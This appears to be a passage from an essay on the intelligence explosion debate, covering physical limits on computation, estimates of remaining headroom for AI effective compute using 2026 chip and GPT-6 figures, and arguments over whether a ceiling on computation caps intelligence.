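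Lloyd's hypothetical laptop is unlikely ever to be built. All of its mass would have to turn into energy, and its memory would be a plasma at almost 600 million kelvin. Correcting errors means erasing bits, which gives off heat. Even with only one error in ten billion operations, the laptop would have to get rid of 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, slightly more than the output of the Sun. Lloyd therefore thinks it would have to run more slowly than the limit allows.

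Lloyd also calculates that if each of the roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei in a kilogram of ordinary matter stored one bit and took part in 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations per second. This is ten orders of magnitude below the limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ and still assumes control over every nucleus. No kilogram can exceed that limit, but this doesn't show that anyone could build a machine that comes close. Lloyd warns that there is no guarantee of ever reaching these limits. Small quantum computers do reach the speed limit for the energy that drives their operations, but that energy is a minute fraction of the energy in their mass.

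### Limits of a technology

Markov separates the fundamental limits on computation from the limits of materials, devices, circuits and whole systems. Only the fundamental limits hold for every possible machine. People who say that computing is running into the laws of physics often mean the narrower limits of silicon transistors.

Engineers have got round several of the other limits. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and the standard formula for diffraction suggests that a laser with a wavelength of 193 nanometres can't produce features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers still used such lasers for the 45-nanometre to 22-nanometre generations of chips, and later for the 14-nanometre generation, partly by distorting the stencil in advance so that the blurred image came out right. When an insulating layer inside the transistor had shrunk to a few atoms thick, designers changed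 the transistor's shape so that the layer could be thicker. In June 2026 IBM presented a chip technology that stacks transistors vertically and fits almost 100 billion of them on a chip the size of a fingernail. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that this is nearly twice the density of IBM's 2-nanometre chip from 2021.

Other technological limits have held. For decades, smaller transistors used correspondingly less power, so chips could become denser without getting hotter. This scaling stopped in the mid-2000s. Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it was too hard to cool, and a forecast of 10 gigahertz for the 45-nanometre generation was about three times too high.

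Ordinary logic also has a minimum energy use well above Landauer's bound. Frank explains in *Introduction to Reversible Computing* that a conventional gate dissipates roughly all of its signal's energy, and that thermal noise limits how weak the signal can be. The chance that noise supplies an energy E is roughly e^(−E/kT), so keeping errors down to one in 10²⁰ requires a signal of about 46kT, which is 66 times Landauer's bound. A sceptic who argues that present chips are near a physical limit should use a figure like this and defend the assumption that chips will keep working this way.

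Markov considers the fundamental limits on energy and speed too loose to constrain practical computers. One calculation he cites put the end of Moore's law 600 years away, while the chip industry at the time expected it within ten to twenty years, for technical and economic reasons. This weakens the case for predicting an early slowdown from fundamental physics alone, though a particular technology can still stop improving much sooner.

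### Amounts without dates

The limits can be written as amounts per unit of some resource, and anyone with more of the resource can have more computation.

| Limit | Most that physics allows | Ways to get more |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule of heat at 300 K | More energy, colder surroundings, fewer erasures |
| Margolus–Levitin | 3 × 10³³ operations per second per joule held | More energy |
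| Bremermann | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram | More mass |
| Bekenstein | 2.9 × 10²⁶ bits per joule per metre of radius | More energy, a larger region |
| Speed of light | 30 centimetres per nanosecond | A smaller machine, more parallel work |

The ceiling on total computation also depends on how much energy and matter is available. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits since the Big Bang, excluding bits stored in gravity. This is good evidence that computation has a ceiling, though an extremely high one.

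None of the formulas contains a date or a growth rate. "Per second" in the table refers to how fast a computer runs, not how fast computers improve. Computing per kilogram could rise by twenty orders of magnitude in an afternoon, or not rise at all for a thousand years, without breaking any of the limits, as long as it stayed below them. The speed of light comes closest to limiting the pace of progress, because it restricts how quickly anyone can gather matter from space, but that restriction is weak within the solar system, where light travels from the Sun to Neptune in about four hours.

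Predicting when computers will reach the physical limits requires a growth rate, which the limits don't provide. Lloyd put the gap between the computers of 2000 and the ultimate laptop at forty orders of magnitude, and calculated that Moore's law would close it in 250 years. The size of the gap depends on physics, but the 250 years also depend on a doubling time of about two years. Lloyd calls Moore's law a law of human ingenuity and thinks it highly unlikely to last that long. With one doubling a year, the gap would close in about 133 years, and with one a decade, in more than 1,300.

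## How far present machines are from the ceilings

Estimating headroom requires both the ceiling and the present level. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put the total headroom for AI at about 24 orders of magnitude of effective compute if people use only the sunlight that reaches Earth, and about 33 if they capture the Sun's whole output. Some parts of these estimates rest on physics, and others on little more than opinion.

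### The accounting

Davidson and colleagues treat effective compute as the product of three factors. Software determines how much each FLOP achieves, chip technology determines how many FLOP a chip performs per joule, and chip production determines how many joules per second go into AI chips. Because the factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add. The calculations are in Forethought's research note on effective physical limits.

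The software line starts from human learning, which takes about 10²⁴ FLOP over thirty years. Forethought guessed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ FLOP, on the assumption that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of those FLOP were as useful as one in a brain, GPT-6 would need 100,000 times as much computation as a person needs, which leaves 5 orders of magnitude for better software. Brains are probably not the best possible learners either, and Forethought allowed another 4 to 10 orders for that. The range is then 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. (The summary of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* has 13 and the body has 12, so the totals also appear as 23 and 32.)

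For chips, Forethought allowed a 200-fold improvement within present silicon technology, or about 2 orders, and about 6 if chips approach Landauer's bound. The larger figure takes three steps:

1. At room temperature, a joule pays for at most 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures.
2. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one loses 8 bits. Adding a little for intermediate results makes 10 erasures per FLOP, and so a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.
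3. Chips in early 2025 managed about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which is 6.5 orders lower.

The production estimate is based on energy. Data centres used 1–1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10–20% of that, so AI chips used 0.1–0.3%. Their share could grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by about 3,000. The combined increase is a factor of 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounded down to 5. Capturing all of the Sun's light would add another factor of roughly a billion, since Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of it.

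Davidson and colleagues also express the result as a number of jumps in capability. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced one jump like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that relationship holds, 24 orders of magnitude would produce eight such jumps.

### The chip line with 2026 hardware

NVIDIA publishes figures for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 chips from its 2026 generation, Rubin. Dividing the site's speed by its power gives the FLOP per joule for the whole site, which is a stricter measure than the chip's efficiency alone.

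How far a chip is from the ceiling depends on the number format. A chip can do far more operations per second on 4-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, because shorter numbers need less circuitry. Landauer's bound also allows more operations on shorter numbers, since each operation erases fewer bits. The table extends Forethought's rule of 10 erasures per 8-bit operation to 5 at 4 bits and 20 at 16 bits.

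| Number format | Site speed, FLOP per second | FLOP per joule | Ceiling from Landauer's bound | Headroom in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 |
| 8-bit | 7 × 10²⁰ | 7 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 |
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 7.0 |

Forethought's figure of 6.5 orders of magnitude therefore still holds after the update, provided that the speed and the ceiling are for the same number format. Comparing 4-bit speed with the 8-bit ceiling gives 6.3, and using 16-bit speed gives 7.3. NVIDIA also advertises 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second for the site, but that figure is for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. All of these are peak speeds, and real workloads run slower.

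### How far ordinary silicon can go

The 200-fold figure comes from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a study by researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. The researchers estimated the least energy that a 4-bit operation could use in CMOS, the technology of nearly all present chips. They considered transistor switching, wire charging and current leakage.

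A transistor needs between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules to switch reliably, well above Landauer's bound. A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and about a tenth of them switch in each operation, so an operation takes at least 30 switches. Control circuits and other overheads could raise that to 3,000. One joule is therefore enough for between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, a range of three and a half orders of magnitude with a geometric midpoint of 1.9 × 10¹⁶.

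Wires lower the estimate. The energy needed to charge a wire depends on its capacitance, and the capacitance of a centimetre of wire has hardly changed in ten to twenty years, even though transistors have shrunk. In Ho and colleagues' illustrative figures for modern chips, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), sending one bit across the chip takes 600 femtojoules, and fetching an 8-bit number from memory takes about 40,000. Their combined estimate of the ceiling is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They aimed to be right to within an order of magnitude, and they left out reversible logic.

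This ceiling is about 340 times the Rubin site's efficiency, or 2.5 orders of magnitude above it. The headroom is larger than the factor of 200 given for 2023 because the earlier figure assumes a higher baseline. It implies that chips in 2023 could do about 2.4 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, more than the Rubin site does now. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip in 2023, at 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues assume at one point that a multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits. By that rule an H100 would do 16 times as many operations at 4 bits, or 2.2 × 10¹³ per joule, which may be where the baseline came from. Rubin's actual gain from 16 bits to 4 is about ninefold.

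Other experts see much less room for improvement. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023), a set of slides from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, puts conventional chips only about a factor of ten from their ultimate limit. That figure is for low-level circuits, so better chip layouts might allow some further gain. The slides also put the practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic at the energy the brain uses each time a synapse fires. If that is about 10⁻¹⁴ joules, a common rough estimate, the Rubin site uses 14 times as much per 8-bit operation, which is roughly consistent with the tenfold claim.

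So if AI stays on conventional silicon, a chip ceiling only one to two and a half orders of magnitude away is defensible. The other four or more orders require a different kind of hardware. Even the full 6.6 orders is optimistic for ordinary logic, because a conventional multiplier also erases bits at its internal gates. If each 4-bit operation took 30 switches, each dissipating exactly Landauer's bound, the ceiling would be 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about a fifth of the figure in the table.

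### Comparison with the brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for human learning is based on the assumption that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 20 watts, that would be 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, seven times as many as the Rubin site does at 8 bits. The rate of 10¹⁵ is much less certain than the power, which is well established, because nobody knows which events in the brain count as operations. Sandberg's blog post *Energetics of the brain and AI* collects estimates that differ by many orders of magnitude. The table compares some of them with the Rubin site.

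| Estimate | Operations per second | Operations per joule at 20 watts | Brain's efficiency relative to the Rubin site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ralph Merkle (1989), low end | 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1/14 |
| Figure behind the software line | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 7 times |
| Median of a collection by AI Impacts | 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 7,000 times |
| Implied by Lawrence Krauss | 4 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 3 million times |

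Krauss, a physicist, used the comparison to argue that thinking computers were a long way off. He calculated that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about a trillion times as much power as a brain. If efficiency doubled every three years, the 40 doublings needed to close the gap would take 120 years. Sandberg used the energy use of an average computer at the time to estimate how many operations Krauss had assumed. A machine as efficient as the Rubin site could do that many 8-bit operations on about 57 megawatts, or 10¹⁵ per second on about 140 watts.

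Physics rules out the highest estimates of the brain's computing speed. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. (Sandberg's post gives a limit more than twice as high because it uses too low an energy per bit.) Sandberg once used 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP per second "just to be on the safe side". Simulating a brain on a computer could require speeds that high, but the brain itself can't perform that many irreversible operations.

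How close the brain comes to Landauer's bound depends on what we count as its computation. If we count every calculation in a detailed simulation of the electrical currents at each synapse, the brain is within a factor of about ten of the bound. If we instead count the information that neurons lose as they fire, which one model puts at roughly one bit per spike, the brain loses about 10¹¹ bits per second and is some eleven orders of magnitude from the bound. Comparing chips with the brain therefore can't show whether chips are close to a limit. The brain does show that 20 watts are enough for human intelligence, and a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains.

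### The software line

Forethought's guess about GPT-6 turned out to be about a hundred times too high. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before, but GPT-5 used less in pretraining than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* predicted that growth would resume with GPT-6, but not that it would return to the earlier trend.

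The best public evidence on GPT-6 is a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company trained it on more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips. A Chinese gaming site reported it in 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026). The number of FLOP then follows from a few assumptions:

1. Rubin does 5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit FLOP per second, five times as many as Blackwell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. One Blackwell chip therefore does about 10¹⁶.
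2. If Blackwell runs half as fast at 8 bits, as Rubin does, 100,000 chips have a peak speed of 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.
3. Three months at a third of peak speed, which is plausible for a large training run, come to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

A second method gives nearly the same estimate. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs a month. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP per run, three months would allow about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The true figure for GPT-6 could easily be three times higher or lower, but it could not be 10²⁹. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that the campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts that companies were discussing for 2030 would support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

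GPT-6 used 10²⁷ FLOP in training, a thousand times as much computation as human learning, so the gap is 3 orders of magnitude instead of 5. The smaller training run implies that present software already gets more out of each FLOP than Forethought assumed, which leaves less headroom. But the gap is only as reliable as the estimate of the brain's computation. If the brain does 10¹⁸ operations per second, human learning takes 10²⁷ operations and there is no gap. If it does 10¹³, the gap is 5 orders again. The calculation also makes the simplifying assumption that GPT-6 and a human expert are equally capable per unit of computation.

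The rest of the software line, the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, comes from possible gains that Davidson and Houlden list in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

| Possible gain over human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
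| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

The reasoning is clearest for the first row. As a rule of thumb, a language model needs about 20 pieces of training data per parameter. The brain has something like 10¹⁴ synapses, which play the role of parameters, but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in thirty years. If the same rule applied to brains, which is far from certain, people would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of data to finish learning, far more than they take in over a lifetime.

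Multiplying the low ends of the table gives a gain of about 7,000 times, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives 14 orders. Davidson and Houlden cut the 14 to 10 because it seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. The cut lowers the midpoint of the software line from 9 orders to 7.

The paper's estimates here involve, in its own words, "a fair amount of guesswork". A critic asked Davidson why a better learning algorithm should give a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or three million times, since known physical limits hardly constrain it. Davidson replied that the method was to interview people about how software could improve on the brain, ask them to guess the size of each gain, and have others review the results. Davidson also accepted that the real uncertainty is much wider than the published range, and that a wider range would make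 very dramatic explosions more likely.

There are also reasons to expect a gain of less than ten orders of magnitude. The efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 once improved a hundredfold in three years, and Davidson and Houlden know of no example of a much bigger gain over any period. Ten orders of magnitude would require five successive hundredfold improvements.

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of software gains is about getting more capability from a fixed amount of computation, and they expect the room for shrinking the computation to be much smaller. They therefore reject the inference that software ten orders of magnitude better than the brain could train a human-level system with 10¹⁴ FLOP, which a single Rubin chip could perform in about six milliseconds.

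Landauer's bound follows from physical law and does not depend on engineers' forecasts about chips. No such law supports the software line, so calling it a physical limit overstates how firmly it is established. The revised sum uses the new GPT-6 figure, the Rubin efficiency and the unrounded production estimate.

| Source of headroom | 2025 estimate, orders of magnitude | Revised |
|---|---|---|
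| Software | 12 or 13 | 10 (range 7 to 13) |
| Chips, up to Landauer's bound | 6 | 6.6 |
| Production, with sunlight reaching Earth | 5 | 5.5 |
| **Total on Earth** | **23 or 24** | **22** |
| Production, with the Sun's whole output | 9 more | 9 more |
| **Total with the whole Sun** | **32 or 33** | **31** |

The production entry is the most out of date, because it starts from AI's share of electricity in early 2025. Each tenfold increase in AI's power use since then would reduce it by one order of magnitude.

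Even without gains from software, Earth has room for 12 orders of magnitude of growth. If Sandia's tenfold limit for silicon also holds and no other kind of chip replaces it, 6.5 orders of magnitude remain, a factor of about three million. Nearly all of that would have to come from building more power plants and chips. A sceptic can reasonably argue that this would be slow, but not that the ceiling is near.

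### From headroom to years

Chips' energy efficiency would have to double 21.6 times to close the gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude between them and Landauer's bound. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has risen by 40% a year, which means it doubles every two years. Chips would reach the bound in 43 years at that pace, or in a little over four years at ten times that pace.

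| Doubling time of chip efficiency | Years to the silicon limit (factor of 340) | Years to Landauer's bound (6.5 orders) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 years (computers in general since 2000) | 23 | 58 |
| 2 years (leading AI chips) | 17 | 43 |
| 1.5 years (computers from 1946 to 2000) | 13 | 32 |
| 0.2 years (ten times the pace of AI chips) | 1.7 | 4.3 |

This is why published dates for the same ceiling differ. In an older post on the energy needs of a singularity, Sandberg extrapolated a doubling time of 1.57 years and estimated that computers would reach Landauer's bound around 2048. Extrapolating from 2026 with the two-year doubling time of AI chips gives a date of about 2070.

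Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, 24 orders of magnitude of growth would take 24 years, and the revised 22 would take 22. Davidson and colleagues break the tenfold growth down into roughly 4.2-fold growth in computation and threefold growth in the efficiency of algorithms. More efficient chips explain only a factor of 1.4 of the 4.2, and the remaining factor of three comes from more chips, more power and longer training runs. If each part kept growing at its own recent rate, the 5.5 orders of magnitude from production would run out after about 12 years, the 10 from software after 21, and the gains from chip efficiency only after 45. Total growth would therefore start to slow after about 12 years, with most of the possible gains in chip efficiency still unused, unless chip design sped up or solar power moved into space.

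At the other extreme, Davidson and colleagues find it conceivable that effective compute could double every day or so, about a hundred times faster than now. They base this partly on the fact that some software improvements take only a day to test, and partly on fruit flies, whose population, and so their total number of brains, can double in days. At one doubling a day, 24 orders of magnitude would take 80 days. They present this rate as a theoretical maximum and stress how hard it is to estimate.

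A recent change at OpenAI shows how quickly a measured rate of progress can go out of date. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly each one predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A further fall of 0.3 would take about 14 years at the first rate and about two at the second. Loss is a different quantity from effective compute, so the factor of seven doesn't carry over to the dates above.

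## Whether a ceiling on computation is a ceiling on intelligence

The estimate of about 22 orders of magnitude of headroom on Earth is for effective compute, whereas Good's argument is about intelligence. It doesn't follow that intelligence can also rise by 22 orders of magnitude, and it isn't clear what such a rise would mean.

A ceiling on computation implies a ceiling on how well any computer can do on a fixed test of intelligence. A computer with finite memory and a finite number of operations can run only finitely many different programs, so at least one of them would have the highest score. But the height of the first ceiling is weak evidence of the height of the second. Ability could stop rising long before computation does, or rise so slowly that huge amounts of computation add little.

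### Games with a best move

Hutter illustrates the first possibility with imaginary worlds that contain only one game. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 possible positions, so even a slow computer can find the best move in each almost instantly. A player who always makes those moves never loses, and more computation can't improve on that. In such a world, computers could become a trillion times faster without any gain in intelligence.

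Chess has a perfect strategy too, but nobody can carry it out. There are roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A table of the best move in each, stored at one silicon atom per position, would weigh about a three-thousandth as much as the Moon. Hutter suspects that the universe has enough matter for a perfect chess player but probably not for a perfect Go player. The number of positions suggests the same, since Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ and the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. (This is a rough guide, because a perfect player might not need to store every position.)

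A ceiling on computation is a good guide to the ceiling on ability only for tasks that are more like Go than tic-tac-toe. Physical limits on computation would probably stop a Go player from reaching perfect play, but a tic-tac-toe player can play perfectly with very little computation, and more would not help.

### A measure of intelligence with a maximum

Most of life is less tidy than a board game, but Hutter and Shane Legg have proposed a measure that covers every task a computer could simulate. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of an agent π is

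Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1.

A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest score. It considers every computable hypothesis that fits its observations so far, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real machine can do this, because it would take infinite computation. Even infinite computation would not produce a higher score, so on this measure intelligence has a ceiling that does not depend on physics.

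The ceiling also applies to learning. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI's prediction method has the lowest possible average error across all computable environments. A machine with more computation can get closer to that optimum, but it can't extract information that isn't in the data.

Hutter notes that a maximum would, at face value, make an intelligence explosion impossible. He does not accept that conclusion outright, because a tiny difference near the top of the scale might still matter a great deal, as in his chess example. The weights are another reason for caution, since an environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long can change the score by at most 10⁻³⁰¹. Two agents could therefore have almost identical scores even though only one could design a better computer chip. So even if people were close to the maximum of this measure, machines might still have much room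 to improve at tasks that matter.

### Ceilings that more computation does not raise

Some problems cannot be solved by any amount of intelligence alone. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, could still lose an unbalanced game, and might still be unable to predict chaotic systems or the behaviour of other agents.

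Chaos limits prediction because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days and the forecast is useless once the error has grown a thousandfold. The forecast then lasts about 20 days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would add another 20 days. A thousand times more computation would add almost nothing if the calculation was already more accurate than the measurements.

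Ord also lists several ceilings that come from AI developers' resources and methods. The right-hand column of the table adds what might raise each one.

| Source of the ceiling | Why progress might stop there | What might raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Much knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on context | New data and experiments |
| Type of algorithm | The best neural network may make poor use of its computation | A different type of algorithm |
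| Type of hardware | The best silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits | A different type of hardware |
| Resources | The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars | Slow expansion to other stars |
| The first self-improving AI | Its own flaws may limit what it can build | A different starting point |

Extra chips don't help with the first two rows. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as whether a program passes its tests. Ord thinks that performance may plateau in areas with no such check. If so, even a system with unlimited effective compute might not surpass people in every area. This is a good reason not to assume that AI can become much more intelligent just because effective compute can still grow.

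Most of these ceilings, however, apply only to a particular method, and developers can change the method. These ceilings could stop an explosion early, but they don't establish Claim A, that there is a level no intelligence can pass.

### Twenty orders of magnitude as twenty steps

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. His main evidence comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which compared computing power and performance in five fields. It found that performance improved only linearly as computation grew exponentially, so each tenfold increase in computation brought roughly the same gain as the one before. If that pattern held, 20 orders of magnitude more computation would bring 20 equal gains in performance.

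| Field | Gain per tenfold increase in computation | Gain after 20 such increases |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 4,840 points |
| Go | 246 rating points | 4,920 points |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100 | 134 points |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | A third of a degree | 6.7 degrees |
| BP's success rate in drilling for oil | 43 percentage points | 860 percentage points |

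Some of the results in the last column are impossible, because a protein prediction can't score more than 100 and no more than 100% of wells can succeed. The straight-line trends must therefore level off well before computation has grown by 20 orders of magnitude. That supports Thorstad's doubts in one way, since performance on these tasks reaches its maximum early, but it also means that the trends can't be used to predict the effect of 20 orders of magnitude more computation.

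The chess figure depends on the scale because, as Ord points out, an Elo rating is essentially a logarithm of the odds of winning. A lead of d points corresponds to odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, where the odds are the stronger player's expected score divided by the weaker player's.

| Increase in computation | Rating gain | Odds against the original program |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 242 | 4 to 1 |
| 1,000 times | 726 | 65 to 1 |
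| 10¹⁰ times | 2,420 | 1.1 million to 1 |
| 10²⁰ times | 4,840 | 1.3 trillion to 1 |

Strength measured by odds rises with roughly the 0.6th power of computation, so ten times the computation makes the odds only about four times better. Thorstad is still right that growth is less than proportional. But if computation doubled every year, the odds would double about every 20 months, so growth over time would be exponential rather than linear.

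It is hard to say which scale is right for intelligence. Chalmers points out that if the argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithm, so the measure has to fit what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Elo ratings are a poor basis for percentage growth because their zero point is arbitrary, so a player rated 3,000 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,500 in any useful sense.

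Comparing the steps with known differences in ability avoids some of this trouble. In 2021 the best chess program, Stockfish, had a rating of 3,547. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, reached in 2014. The gap of 665 points means odds of about 46 to 1 in Stockfish's favor, and at 242 points per step it corresponds to 560 times as much computation. Fewer than three steps therefore separate a program that plays as well as the best human from one that beats him almost every time. Machines can far surpass people even with logarithmic returns if each step is large by human standards.

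*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, makes a similar point about brains. A person has about 86 billion neurons and a cat about 760 million, a difference of only two orders of magnitude. (An elephant has 267 billion, so neuron count alone clearly doesn't determine intelligence.) The essay also argues that small advantages add up. Ignoring draws, a chess program rated 3,358 would be expected to win 94% of its games against Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8% of five-game matches.

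In chess, more computation will probably stop improving play at some point. Suppose, for illustration, that Stockfish would lose nine games out of ten to a perfect player and draw the tenth. Its expected score would be 5%, which puts the perfect player 511 Elo points ahead. At 242 points per order of magnitude of computation, programs would reach perfection after about two more orders of magnitude, and the other 18 would add nothing.

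The size of a step is also uncertain. Thompson and colleagues calculate that computing power explains 88% of the variation in the strength of chess programs, but software improved over the same decades, and a correlation can't fully separate the two effects. According to another study they cite, a modern program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of former world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in the 1990s, needed 480 specialised chess processors. More computation alone may therefore add fewer than 242 points per step, and better software can raise ability without new hardware.

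Thorstad's second argument is based on transistor counts. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which many people would find implausible. He reasonably asks anyone who believes it to explain what "33 million times more intelligent" means, and why intelligence in that sense would bring a proportionate ability to design better machines. The argument works well against proportionality, but it doesn't show that intelligence grows only logarithmically with hardware, since the actual rate could be somewhere in between.

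Computational complexity is a further reason to expect small returns from more computation. For some problems, the work doubles each time the problem grows by one item, so twenty orders of magnitude more computation would allow only 66 more items. In the worst case, the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, becomes intractable in this way. But *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest. Worst-case difficulty is a weak guide to ability when typical cases are easier or when a nearly perfect answer is good enough.

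### Whether people are already near the top

Even a low ceiling would leave room for an explosion if people were far below it. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought people close to an upper limit on intelligence. Chalmers also thinks it unlikely that people are stuck at a local maximum, where every small change makes a mind worse. Minds can differ in enormously many ways, and a designer can jump to a distant design without going through the ones in between.

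This argument is persuasive for general ability. The human brain has to run on about 20 watts, fit through the birth canal and grow from a single cell, and it would be a strange coincidence if the best mind under those constraints were also the best mind possible. The argument is weaker for particular tasks. Most adults play tic-tac-toe perfectly, which is no coincidence because the ceiling on skill is low enough for many different minds to reach.

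Hutter also doubts that people are near the upper limit of intelligence, but he can't rule it out. Some human behaviour that seemed irrational makes sense once the person's goals are clear, so people may be better at achieving their goals than they seem. If people were close to the limit, machines could surpass them only in speed and in access to information. An outsider could then record what the machines did, play it back in slow motion and understand it.

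Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI will plateau near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count. Developers can copy a system millions of times and run the copies faster than any person can think. Hutter is more cautious about groups, because adding individuals to a decision does not clearly make it more intelligent.

### Forecasting, persuasion and mathematics

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people already perform close to the best possible level at many real-world tasks, because much of the error comes from chance and no forecaster or planner could remove it. They accept that machines can far surpass people at chess, but think relatively few real-world tasks are like it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical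 events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Chance can produce a ceiling on how much intelligence improves a forecast. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given everything anyone can know. A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25. Saying 60% scores 0.22 on average, and the best possible forecast, 70%, scores 0.21. A forecast of 60% therefore achieves three quarters of the possible improvement, and a superintelligence with the same information could lower the average score by only another 0.01.

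A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so a system can't overcome them by improving its own design. A critical response, *ai is not normal technology*, disputes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion and expects the evidence to falsify them. Evidence from 2026 bears on both sets of predictions.

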